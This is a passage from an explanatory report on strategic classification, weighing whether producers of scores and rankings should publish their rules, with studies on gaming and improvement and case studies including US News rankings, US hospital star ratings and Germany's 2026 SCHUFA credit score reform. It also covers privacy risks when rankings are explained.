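The price of opacity can also be negative. Ghalme and colleagues studied an "optimistic" producer, which designs its rule for people who know it and then hides it. The training course did this when it hid a cut-off of 80. If it were sure that nobody would game a hidden rule, it could use a cut-off of 70, admit exactly the suitable applicants and save them from having to buy points. If it knew that everyone guessed 70, it could set the cut-off at 71. Applicants from 60 to 69 would then buy their way to 70 and fail, and the only suitable people rejected would be those with an honest score of exactly 70. Secrecy therefore works best for a producer that knows what people believe, which is hard to find out.

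The case for secrecy is also stronger when some people are better at gaming than others. A cut-off of 80 works in the example because everyone can add the same 10 points. Suppose instead that half the applicants can add 20 points and the rest none, and the course cannot tell them apart. With a published cut-off of 80, the course admits gamers with honest scores as low as 60 and rejects applicants who can't add points and score 79. No other published cut-off separates the suitable from the unsuitable either.

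In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik show that as the stakes rise or gaming becomes easier, a score reveals more about people's ability to game and less about the quality it was meant to measure. Their later work suggests that, without keeping the rule secret, the producer can reduce the incentive to manipulate data by committing to give manipulable data less weight than their past accuracy would justify.

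*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, makes an economic case for hiding the weights. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows better than the employer which is easier. If the employer publishes how much each task counts, the worker can concentrate on the easier one. A worker who is unsure of the weights will divide their effort more evenly to be safe, but also bears more risk for the same total effort. Hiding the weights is more likely to benefit the employer if workers dislike risk and the employer needs both tasks done well. The worker still has to know what the two tasks are, so the argument supports disclosing the factors and hiding only their weights.

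### Disclosing part of the rule

Cohen and colleagues consider producers that reveal partial information about their rule. People start with shared beliefs about which rule the producer might be using. The producer then truthfully narrows the possibilities, for instance by naming the most important factors or ruling some out, and people respond to the rules that are still possible.

Their results for a single score apply to the training course, where each extra point costs an applicant a tenth of what admission is worth. If the course announces that the cut-off lies between 65 and 80, and applicants consider every value in that range equally likely, each extra point raises their chance of admission by at most a fifteenth. That isn't worth the cost, so nobody buys any points. If the actual cut-off is 70, the course also makes no mistakes.

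If the course instead announces only that the cut-off lies between 74 and 80, each extra point in that range raises an applicant's chance of admission by a sixth, and anyone who buys points will buy enough to reach 80. Only applicants with an honest score of at least 70 can afford that. The course therefore admits all the suitable applicants and no others, wherever in the range the cut-off lies, but they pay as much as they would if it had announced a cut-off of 80.

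These results depend heavily on what people believe. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, rescaled here to scores from 0 to 100, applicants are suitable from 95, the cut-off is 100, and admission is worth up to 50 points of gaming. If the producer publishes the cut-off, it wrongly admits everyone from 50 to 95, or 45 percent of applicants. Suppose it says only that the cut-off is either 90 or 100, and people think 90 is nine times as likely. Most unsuitable applicants who game will stop at 90 and fail. Only those at 95 or above will find it worth going on to 100 for the remaining 10 percent chance, so the producer makes no mistakes. The producer's statement is true, but it benefits because people wrongly believe the cut-off is probably 90.

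The best choice also depends on which mistakes matter most to the producer. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a single score with a cut-off no lower than the true standard, full disclosure minimises the share of suitable people the producer rejects. Revealing nothing never lets in more unsuitable people than full disclosure, and sometimes lets in fewer. A scholarship fund that fears overlooking talent therefore has more reason to publish its cut-off than a lender that fears bad loans. The proof assumes that everyone has the same beliefs and finds it equally hard to game the score.

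### When people prepare for the worst

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) drops the assumption that people attach probabilities to the possible rules. It assumes instead that they are cautious and change their data only if the change would satisfy every rule the producer might use. For example, a firm might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who want to be sure of passing must prepare for both, which is easier for those who are already good at both.

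In this model, hiding only the cut-off works like making gaming harder, and it cannot raise the best achievable accuracy above what it would be if nobody gamed. Announcing several rules can do more, because people must satisfy all of them. On artificial data chosen to show this effect, a rule that ignored gaming was right 62.9 percent of the time, and a published rule designed to withstand gaming was right 88.4 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.5 percent when people faced two possible rules and to 99.2 percent with three.

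More ambiguity can make outcomes worse. In another simulation, the social burden fell at first as the number of possible rules grew, and then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld also used US employment data to test what happens when a producer designs a rule for full disclosure and then hides its exact weights within a range. As the range widened, accuracy fell quickly to 50 percent, no better than a coin toss on these data. A producer that wants to withhold part of its rule needs to design the rule with that in mind, as Ghalme and colleagues' results also suggest.

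### People learn from past decisions

Hardt and colleagues did not consider secrecy a robust defence, because rules can leak and outsiders can often learn them from the decisions. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study a producer that keeps adjusting its rule while people respond to earlier versions. If last year's cut-off was 75 and this year's hidden cut-off is 80, applicants who score 70 to 74 will raise their scores only to 75 and fail.

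In this model, people know all the past rules and average them, giving each rule γ times the weight of the one that followed it (γ is between 0 and 1). Compared with a producer that publishes its current rule, one that keeps it secret can make 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes in some situations, which is 5 times as many when γ is 0.8. In other situations it can make k times as many, where k is the largest number of different honest records that people can make look identical.

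These are worst-case figures for a producer that is still learning, and they assume that some available rule would make no mistakes once people respond to it. A producer that already had that rule and never changed it would lose nothing by hiding it, because people could work it out exactly from past rules. In this model, secrecy hurts the producer when the hidden rule keeps changing.

### Publishing a lottery between rules

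A producer can also publish everything and still leave people uncertain by choosing at random which rule to apply to each person. Suppose a job is worth 10 to an applicant who would fail both a test and a work sample, and gaming either one costs 6. If the employer always uses the test, gaming it is worthwhile. If the employer chooses between the two by coin toss, gaming only one costs 6 for a 50% chance of the job, which is worth 5. Gaming both costs 12, more than the job is worth, so the applicant does better not to game at all.

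Geary and Gouk (2025) show in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that the best published lottery over rules is never less accurate than the best single published rule, since a lottery can always give one rule all the probability. In simulations, mixing two rules improved accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on credit data, 13 on card fraud data and 15 on housing data, depending on how hard gaming was. The lottery had no advantage when gaming was very easy or very hard.

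Geary and Gouk also compared the lottery with a single hidden rule. The hidden rule did as well or better while people had little information. Once people began to pool reports of their results, 5 percent of which were wrong, the hidden rule's accuracy on the card-fraud data fell below the lottery's within 100 reports. Pooling did much less damage to the lottery, because earlier draws do not help anyone predict the next one.

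A lottery has a drawback for applicants, since two people with identical records can get different results. Applicants also need a way to check that the producer really draws at random, and Geary and Gouk suggest this may require audits or publicly verifiable random numbers.

### When the prize is a position

When places are limited, one applicant's success reduces everyone else's chances, which was not true in the cases so far. If all five job applicants in the earlier example gained 10 points on the referral, every score would rise by 2 and the same two people would get interviews.

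*Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, applicants differ in skill, choose how much effort to make, and win a prize that depends on their final rank. If effort is equally hard for everyone, competition leaves everyone's prize unchanged, because applicants make just enough effort to stop those below from overtaking them. In this setting, a producer therefore has less reason to worry that publishing its formula will scramble the order, but applicants may have more reason to worry, because they can all spend time and money and end up where they started.

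In this model, the school values the higher scores that effort produces, so effort is not necessarily gaming. The school can still reduce the pressure on applicants by making admission less certain for the top scorers. With 20 places and 100 applicants, for instance, it could draw lots among the top 40 instead of admitting the top 20. Applicants as a group do best under a pure lottery, where effort brings no reward. Among schemes with a single cut-off, admitting the top scorers is best for the school, though a scheme with several levels can sometimes be better.

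The order does change if some people have to work harder for the same score. Liu and colleagues compare two groups with equal skills, one of which gains less from its effort, perhaps because its members attended schools with fewer resources. Members of that group rank lower than their skills deserve, and those who are admitted have to work harder for their places. Both problems shrink as the school relies more on chance to decide whom to admit.

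Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, find the same pattern in a model where the producer also judges some groups less accurately than others. When the prize is large and preparing is harder for one group, that group is underrepresented among the winners, however accurately the producer judges it. Publishing the formula would let everyone prepare for it, but preparing would still be harder for that group.

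### Gaming and improvement

Most of these models treat every response to a rule as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that some people respond by improving instead. In their model, a person divides effort among several activities, each of which raises certain measured factors, and the producer's rule determines which activities are worth the effort.

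Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's exam mark and 2 to the coursework mark, while an hour of copying adds 3 points to coursework only. If the exam counts for 20 percent of the total, an hour of study adds 2 points to the total and an hour of copying adds 2.4, so copying raises the total more. If the exam counts for half, copying adds only 1.5 points, so studying raises the total more. The teacher gains by publishing the equal weights, because students who know them have a reason to study.

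Weights cannot always achieve this. If a ghost-writer could add 3 points to both marks for every hour of the student's effort, no weighting of exam and coursework would make studying a better use of that hour. Kleinberg and Raghavan identify exactly when a producer can induce a given kind of effort.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that the prospect of later rewards can encourage people to improve rather than game the ranking. In a single round, a producer cannot induce improvement if improvement costs more per point than gaming. If people pass through several levels, such as a series of promotions, the long-term cost of improvement falls from c to (1 − βγ)c, where β reflects how far ahead people look, γ reflects how much of their improvement lasts, and both are between 0 and 1. If βγ is 0.6, improvement that costs 20 has a long-term cost of 8, so it can compete with gaming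 that costs 10.

People just below a cut-off are the most tempted to game. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), gaming takes little effort but may fail, while improvement is reliable but takes more effort. People close to the cut-off choose to game, while those further away choose to improve if the effort required is low enough. Counterfactual explanations may therefore encourage gaming most among people who narrowly missed the cut-off.

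Secrecy can also discourage improvement, because people cannot work on a factor if they do not know it counts. Even knowing the rule may not be enough. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who may not fully understand the rule or how one factor affects another. Such people may need advice on how to improve as well as a list of factors.

### Which factors are safe to disclose?

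Whether a factor is safe to disclose depends largely on what people can do with the knowledge. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes *causal* factors, which change the quality the producer wants to predict when people change them, from *proxies*, which do not. Studying is a causal factor because studying more makes someone a better student. Class rank is a proxy because a student can raise it by moving to an easier school without becoming a better student.

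| Factor | Does changing it improve the person? | Can the producer verify it? | Risk of gaming if disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books in the home | Not if nobody reads them | Yes, by counting | High |
| Skills listed on a CV | Only if the applicant learns them | Not from the CV alone | High |
| Number of credit cards | No | Yes, from credit records | High, if opening one is easy |
| Paying bills on time | Probably | Yes, from lenders' records | Low |
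| Supervised test of the job's tasks | Yes, if applicants practise those tasks | Yes | Low, unless the questions leak |

The safest factors to disclose are both causal and verified. Verification stops people from lying about a factor, but not from changing it in a useless way. If a school sent an inspector to count the books, the inspector would find that the parents had really bought them. A causal factor is still easy to fake if nobody verifies it, as when an applicant invents a skill on a CV that really matters for the job.

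A proxy can also be fairly safe if it is hard to fake. Liu and colleagues describe the usual aim of strategic classification as moving weight towards such factors. But a factor that is hard to fake may also be hard to obtain honestly. An unpaid internship is hard to invent if the employer checks references, but many applicants cannot afford to take one.

Producers don't always know which of their factors are causal. Disclosure can help them find out, as Ghalme and colleagues note in describing a study by Bechavod and colleagues. When people respond to a rule by changing a factor, the producer can see whether their later results change too. If borrowers close credit cards to raise their scores but repay no better than before, the lender learns that the number of cards was only a proxy.

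Even for a good factor, the producer may need to keep some details secret. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a technology firm that tells candidates its interview will cover lists and binary trees, two standard ways of organising data. The firm doesn't publish the questions, so candidates have to learn the material rather than memorise answers.

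## What happened when ranking rules became known?

Colombia offers unusually clear evidence of what happens when a ranking rule becomes known, because some officials learned the rule years after it came into use. In the 1990s the government began using a poverty score from 0 to 100 to decide which households could get welfare benefits, with 47 as the cut-off for many programmes. Local officials interviewed the households but did not at first have the formula. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that scores suddenly piled up just below the cut-off when the government released the formula to those officials. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials changed answers to win votes. They could do this without the households knowing the formula.

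The pass marks for New York State's high-school exams were public, and teachers graded papers from their own schools. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) estimated that teachers inflated about 40 percent of the scores near the pass marks. Reforms then barred schools from re-grading narrow fails and moved grading away from students' own schools. These changes ended the inflation even though the pass marks stayed public.

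### An experiment in Kenya

In an experiment with about 1,500 smartphone users in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight revealed a rule to some participants and hid it from others (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). Lenders there already used phone records to score people with no credit history. The participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones.

The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to change by paying people to change it. Participants found text messages easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls easier than incoming ones, which someone else has to make. The researchers' model assumes that each further change costs more than the last. In its simplest form, a person then changes a behaviour by

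change = weight / cost

Here the weight is the amount a person earns for one more unit of the behaviour, and the cost measures how quickly further changes become harder. If a person earns 6 shillings per text and the cost is 2, they send 3 extra texts. If incoming calls earn the same amount but have a cost of 12, the person gets only half an extra call. An ordinary learned rule does not account for these changes. The researchers' alternative fits the weights to the data as they will look after people respond, so it relies less on factors that are easy to change.

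In the main test, participants earned money if a rule placed them in a certain group, such as people with high incomes. Only some of them saw how the rule worked. When people could see the rule, the adjusted version classified them better than the ordinary one. A producer can therefore limit the damage from publishing its weights if it knows how hard each factor is for people to change. The experiment cannot show how borrowers would behave over several years with a large loan at stake, or with paid advisers.

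### False data and real change at universities

In the decades that US News has ranked universities, some have reported false figures. Columbia University claimed that 82.5 percent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a Columbia mathematics professor, estimated from the university's public class directory that the true figure was between 63 and 67 percent. That September the university put it at 57 percent, and US News moved Columbia from 2nd place to 18th. In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students.

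Knowing the exact weights mattered little here. A university can tell from the list of factors alone that small classes help its ranking, and Thaddeus used the same list to decide which figures to check.

The dean of Temple University's business school in Philadelphia had a statistics professor work out what US News had not published about how it weighted the factors in its ranking of online MBA programmes. The school reported false data about its students, and its programme held first place for four years. The false figures lasted because US News did not audit them. A jury convicted the dean of fraud in 2021.

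Other universities changed what they did and reported it truthfully. *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, draws on more than 200 interviews about how US law schools respond to the US News rankings. Some schools moved applicants with lower test scores into part-time programmes, whose scores US News did not count until 2009. Some gave their own graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate, or shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. The interviews show what schools did and why, but not how much of a school's rise or fall in the rankings came from these tactics.

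A school can raise an accurately reported figure either by gaming the ranking or by improving. For years US News rewarded the share of classes with fewer than 20 students, and Northeastern University in Boston capped many classes at 19 during a campaign that took it from 162nd place in 1996 to the top 50 by 2013. Suppose a department has ten classes of 22 students and one lecture of 60. If it caps the classes at 19 and moves the other 30 students into the lecture, its share of small classes rises from 0 to 91 percent, but the average student's class grows from 30 to 42. If it instead hires teachers for two more classes and spreads the 220 students across all twelve, those students get smaller classes and the lecture stays the same size, but the ranking rewards the department almost equally because the share rises to 92 percent.

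### Hospital stars

US hospitals could see the full calculation behind their ratings but objected that they could not predict its results. Since 2016 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people, has given hospitals between one and five stars. CMS published its method and its computer program. Until 2021 it combined the measures in each group, such as patient safety, with a *latent-variable model*, which gives the most weight to measures that rise and fall together, on the assumption that they reflect one hidden quality. The weights depended on each new set of data, so hospitals could not know them in advance.

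In 2018, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned from a preview of Medicare's hospital ratings that it would drop from five stars to three. It traced the drop to the safety group of measures, where most of the weight had moved from a broad measure of patient safety to complications after hip and knee replacements. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) postponed the release of the ratings.

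An example with two measures shows the effect. Suppose a hospital scores 1.0 on infections and −0.5 on surgical complications, where 0 is the national average. If the model gives infections 90 percent of the weight and complications 10 percent, the hospital's safety score is 0.85. If the weights are reversed based on the next year's data, the score falls to −0.35 even though the hospital's scores on both measures are the same.

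Since 2021 CMS has taken a simple average of the measures in each group, which gives this hospital 0.25 every year. It then gives fixed weights of 22 percent each to mortality, safety, readmissions and patient experience, and 12 percent to timely and effective care. A hospital can now plan around the weights, but its stars still depend on other hospitals because CMS compares each measure with the national average and uses the spread of scores to set the boundaries between star levels. There is also no special reason to think equal weights within a group are right. The reform made the ratings more predictable, but not necessarily better at identifying the best hospitals.

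### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, holds data on more than 68 million people, and its scores affect nearly every adult in the country. Landlords, phone companies and banks all use them. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA replaced a scoring method that drew on about 250 data points with one that uses twelve criteria, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA calls the new score "the world's first completely transparent score" for checking creditworthiness.

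The score is the sum of the points for each criterion. Borrowers can calculate it from their own records, unlike colleges in the US News ranking. The table gives the points for each criterion. The points for recent instalment loans, their remaining term and the latest credit line come from a guide by Expatica, a website for foreign residents, and the rest come from SCHUFA.

The last column shows how an invented 28-year-old who has always paid on time scores. She moved home eight months ago and has since opened a second current account. Her first account is ten years old and has an overdraft. Her only credit card is 18 months old, and she has never had a loan.

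| Criterion | Points | What earns the most | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None on record | 264 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None | 82 |
| Credit inquiries by firms other than banks, past 12 months | 0–99 | None or one | 99 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years | 6 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years | 23 |
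| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years | 49 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan, or under three years left | 61 |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | Having or guaranteeing one | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | A firm has reported one | 38 |
| Most recent credit line | 0–36 | None, or more than two years old | 36 |
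| Instalment loan record | 0–19 | A loan repaid in full | 9 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **733** |

Scores from 776 count as outstanding, 709 to 775 as good, 642 to 708 as acceptable and anything lower as sufficient. A person with an unpaid default gets no score. The borrower's 733 is good, and she can see why it isn't outstanding. SCHUFA gives 63 points for ten years at the same address, so if she had lived in her old flat for that long and stayed there, she would have 790. She can also see that her score will rise if she waits. The new account will stop counting after a year, which adds 35 points, and her address and card will earn more points as they age.

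### What people can learn from the points

Because the points are published, outsiders can also object to the score in detail. A homeowner who settled a default last week and has the maximum on everything else scores 835, about 100 points more than the 28-year-old who has never missed a payment. Part of the difference comes from the mortgage. SCHUFA says people with property loans default less often, partly because banks examine them thoroughly before lending. The mortgage is therefore a proxy for reliability, since taking one out does not make a borrower more reliable.

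The default criterion also shows that a criterion's weight can differ from its influence. It has the highest maximum, 264 points, but does not separate the many people who have no defaults. Their scores can differ only on the remaining 735 points. SCHUFA says it cut the weight of inquiries from 40 percent in its old score for banks to about 20 percent. The table is consistent with the new figure, since recent inquiries account for up to 216 of the 999 points, or 22 percent. For people without defaults, however, inquiries account for 29 percent of the points that can vary.

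Some of the rules have odd consequences. According to SCHUFA, someone without a credit card gets 24 points because there is no credit risk, while someone with a new card gets none for the first six months. With no other recent inquiries, a first card therefore lowers the borrower's score by 24 points for its age and another 35 for the inquiry. A year later, the inquiry no longer counts and the borrower gets 23 points for the card, which leaves their score one point lower than before they got it. Someone whose only card is eight months old could gain 10 points by cancelling it.

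SCHUFA also gives 9 points to people who have no instalment loan and 19 to those who have repaid one. Someone with no instalment loan could take out a small one they don't need and repay it, and would gain 10 points once the loan was more than a year old.

These are small gains, and most of the points are hard to game. The criteria that measure age make up 244 points, and nobody can open a bank account that is already twenty years old. To raise a score, SCHUFA recommends paying bills on time, taking one large loan instead of several small ones, keeping financial products for a long time, and applying for new ones within a short period, since it counts inquiries within 28 days only once. Paying on time is an improvement by any standard. Fitting applications into four weeks changes only the count, although SCHUFA designed the rule so that people could compare offers without losing points each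 time.

No one yet knows whether people now game the score on a large scale. Borrowers have had access to the points for less than nine months, and several criteria cover a full year. SCHUFA would have to wait for loans to default before it could tell whether, for example, people who keep old cards still repay as reliably as such people did before they knew the rule.

### Is the simple score as accurate?

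SCHUFA says its new score predicts defaults with high accuracy and that tests by its business customers confirm this. Huertas, a lawyer who advises financial firms, repeats this claim without giving error rates. He also advises lenders to check whether twelve criteria are enough for their purposes.

A convincing test would score the same borrowers with the old and the new method and then follow their repayments. The tester would pair every borrower who repaid with every borrower who defaulted, and count how often each method gave the higher score to the one who repaid. A random score would get 50 percent of the pairs right. If the old score got 80 percent and the new one 79, most people would probably accept the loss in exchange for a score they can check. A drop to 70 would be harder to defend. Kruschel and colleagues' comparison of readable and complex models gives some reason to expect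 a small loss, but none of their tests used SCHUFA's data.

The change of method moved fewer people to a different band than the complaints about it might suggest. According to SCHUFA figures reported by Huertas, 83 percent of consumers stay in the same band, 9 percent move up and 8 percent move down, mostly from the top band to the next. If these shares hold for all 68 million people on file, more than 5 million of them moved down. The figures don't measure accuracy, since both methods could predict defaults equally well and still put some people in different bands.

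### What people complained about

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), examines complaints that people brought to local advice centres between March and May 2026. It is a qualitative analysis of especially striking cases, and the federation states that it cannot show how common such cases are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. It does show which questions a published formula leaves unanswered.

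Many complaints came from people whose rating had dropped from excellent to good or acceptable although their finances had not changed. They could not find out which factors were responsible, because the twelve criteria explain only the new score. The old formula was secret, and explaining the difference between the two scores requires both formulas. SCHUFA replies that the scores are not comparable, which is correct but doesn't help someone whose phone company now sees a lower rating.

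One man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts felt wronged by his score of 695. His savings could not help him because none of the criteria measure savings or income. Being free of debt cannot fully explain his score, since a person with no mortgage, no loan history and no credit card, but the maximum on everything else, would score 877. He must have lost at least another 182 points on other criteria, perhaps for a recent move, a recently opened bank account or several inquiries. A breakdown of his points would quickly show him which criteria lowered his score.

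SCHUFA provides a free online account with a tool that explains the calculation, but vzbv describes people who asked about their own case and got only general information or no answer.

Knowing the formula is also of limited use if the data are wrong. One man disputed the date from which SCHUFA counted his time at his address, a criterion worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA would correct it only if he supplied an official certificate of registration, which he had to pay for. He could now see how many points he lost to the error, whereas under the old method he might never have known that the date mattered. SCHUFA updates the data and scores in its free account at the start of each quarter, so people may also be calculating their scores from data that are some weeks out of date.

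Other people understood the rules and rejected them. They asked what their flat had to do with their finances, why SCHUFA rewarded a credit card they had never needed, and why they lost points for switching to a cheaper bank. SCHUFA usually answers that people who moved recently or made many applications default more often. Its pages describe these patterns without giving default rates, so readers can check that the points add up but not whether 94 points is the right reward for twenty years in one place. SCHUFA told critics of the rule on switching banks that it was working on a solution. The problem is partly that data protection rules can prevent it from counting a contract after the customer has ended it.

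Young people complained that the new score was unfair to them. A 22-year-old who opened an overdraft account at 18 can earn at most 23 of the 69 points for the oldest bank contract, and careful behaviour cannot earn the rest any sooner. SCHUFA counters that the new score rises faster than the old one when people pay reliably, which should help the young. A consumer advice centre quoted in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* considered the charge of unfairness only partly true.

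Some people told the advice centres that they now felt forced to plan contracts around the score. Staying with an expensive bank to protect an old account does not make a person more likely to repay a loan. This is a social burden, like the points that suitable applicants bought in the training course example. Under the old method, these people might have switched banks and lost points without learning why.

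### The scores that SCHUFA did not publish

Borrowers can now calculate their new SCHUFA score, but a lender may still use an old one. By March 2026, only about a quarter of the firms that had used SCHUFA's old industry-specific scores had switched to the new score. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028, and banks need their supervisor's approval before they switch. A borrower who uses the published points to raise the new score could therefore still be assessed on an old one.

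In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA sells banks a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights. Business customers can also buy further information from a pool of up to 40 items, such as the number of a person's loans. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in a trade publication that had welcomed the new score, accepts that a bank should not judge a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 loan. It objects that consumers see one transparent score while banks may use tools that this transparency does not cover. dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reported that SCHUFA rejected the accusation.

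Borrowers would not learn where a particular bank sets its cut-off from either the published points or the mortgage score. vzbv asks how people can find out how the score affects whether they get a loan or a phone contract. SCHUFA alone cannot answer this, since each lender makes its own decision. The courts are also still deciding how much SCHUFA must explain. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases back for retrial, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

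### Does more explanation bring more trust?

People who complained to the advice centres wanted more detail, but more detail does not always increase trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec tested this with 103 students in an online course. The students graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for biased or inaccurate graders. Some students saw only the final grade. A second group also read a short explanation of how the algorithm adjusted it, and a third got both the explanation and their peers' original grades.

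Students whose grade matched their expectations trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, the short explanation restored trust, but the additional detail reduced it again. This may be because students who saw the original grades could see how far the graders disagreed, or that one grader had given them a higher grade than the final one.

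The groups were small, particularly once divided by whether the grade disappointed the student, so the result needs support from other studies. The result also concerns trust, and more trust is not always better. If peer grades are unreliable, a student who trusts them less after seeing the details has learned something true, and might have good reason to appeal.

In a later experiment, *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues also measured understanding. They showed 199 people an algorithm for university admissions. Some could change an applicant's data and watch the result, as in a score simulator, and some could see the algorithm's inner workings. Both features improved understanding, and the interactive version worked better but took people more time. Neither increased trust in the algorithm, and people who understood it better did not trust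 it more. The participants were not applicants, so the experiment cannot show how someone would react to their own rejection. It suggests that a producer should not judge an explanation by whether people like the ranking more afterwards.

### Showing borrowers their scores

Telling people their result without the formula can change their behaviour. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman tested this with more than 400,000 borrowers from the US student lender Sallie Mae in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021). All of the borrowers could look up their credit score on the lender's website, and a randomly chosen majority also received regular email reminders that the score was available.

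The emails raised the share of borrowers who looked at their score by about 8 percentage points. Borrowers who received them were less likely to fall behind on payments, and their average score rose by 0.7 points. That average includes everyone who ignored the emails. If the whole effect came from the extra 8 percent who looked, their scores would have risen by nearly 9 points on average. In a survey of some of the borrowers, those who had received the emails knew their scores better and were less likely to overestimate them, which suggests why the emails worked.

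Late payments fell, so at least part of the higher score reflected real improvement. The trial compared borrowers who got a reminder with borrowers who did not, and it did not vary how much anyone learned about the formula. It therefore does not show whether SCHUFA will help people more by publishing all twelve criteria than by showing them their score. It does show that many people will not look at a free score unless prompted, and they will probably need the same kind of reminder to look at a published table of points.

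## Can a ranking be explained and checked without exposing other people's data or the producer's model?

Borrowers can calculate the new SCHUFA score from their own records, so it can be explained without mentioning anyone else. A person's place in an ordered list, however, depends on the others in it. In the applicant example, the employer cannot fully explain to C, who came third of five, why C ranked below B without revealing something about B.

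The employer might tell C that, compared with B, C lost 2 points on the test and 6 on experience but gained 6 on the referral. If C knows the weights, C can use this explanation to work out B's whole record. The test has a weight of 0.5, so a loss of 2 points means B's test rating is 4 higher than C's, which makes it 84. In the same way, C can work out that B has 70 for experience and 40 for the referral.

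University College Dublin refused Patrick Kelly a place on a master's course, according to The Irish Times' *Teacher loses challenge to UCD course ruling*. He alleged sex discrimination and asked for the other candidates' applications. The EU's Court of Justice held in *C 104/10 / Judgment* (2011) that the equal-treatment rules gave him no right to see the other candidates' qualifications, but that a refusal to disclose could still undermine the purpose of those rules. The Irish High Court then decided that the other applicants' confidentiality outweighed his claim to unredacted documents, as vLex's *Kelly v National University of Ireland & Director of the Equality Tribunal* records.

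However, an employer cannot safely cite privacy as a reason to say nothing. XpertHR's *EU law does not require employers to disclose details of successful candidate* describes a later case, Meister, in which the Court of Justice held that employers need not describe the person they hired, but that a tribunal may treat their silence as a sign of discrimination.

### How an explanation can identify someone

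Some programs produce counterfactual explanations by finding a real person with a similar record and a better result. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) show in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* that the recipient of such an explanation may be able to identify the other person. They call this an *explanation linkage attack*.

*Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) gives an example of an explanation that exposes another person's data. A bank refuses a loan to Lisa, who is 21, lives in Brussels and earns $50,000. To explain the refusal, a program finds Fiona, who is 24, lives in Antwerp, earns $60,000 and would get a loan. It tells Lisa that she would have got the loan if she had been three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Lisa adds these changes to her own details and gets a 24-year-old woman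 in Antwerp who earns $60,000. Only one person in the bank's data fits, and Lisa could find her name in a public source such as a voter list and so learn Fiona's income.

Removing names does not prevent people from being identified. Goethals cites an estimate that 87 percent of US citizens can be identified from their postcode, gender and date of birth alone.

A ranking can reveal private data even without an explanation. Rahman, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Rank-Based Inference Over Web Databases*, studied the Chinese social network Renren, which let users hide their hometown but still used it to rank search results. A target user ranked third when the searcher's own profile gave Beijing as hometown, but rose to first when the searcher changed it to Shanghai, which suggested that the target came from Shanghai. Rahman and colleagues show how a few more searches could prove it.

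A simulator that shows positions has a similar weakness. C could raise a hypothetical test result until C overtook B, and so learn B's score of 71.

### What each remedy costs

The employer can make its answer less precise in several ways.

| Remedy | What C might learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | The average rating for experience was 55, and C had 50 | C does not learn why B in particular ranked higher |
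| Bands | B had between 61 and 80 for experience | C cannot tell how large the gap was |
| Pseudonyms | "Applicant 2" had ratings of 84, 70 and 40 | Nothing in precision, but people who know B may recognise the record |
| Random noise | The average for experience was about 55, with a stated margin of error | The margin is very wide in a small group |

Updated averages can reveal an individual's result. The five applicants average 82.8 on the test. If A withdraws and the average becomes 83, anyone can calculate A's result as 5 × 82.8 − 4 × 83, which is 82. To prevent this, the employer would have to publish averages only for large groups and avoid updating them each time someone joins or leaves.

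If the employer uses bands 20 points wide, C learns that B was ahead by 1 to 20 rating points on the test and by 11 to 30 on experience. The test lead is worth 0.5 to 10 points in the final score and the experience lead is worth 3.3 to 9, so C knows that B did better on both but not which lead mattered more.

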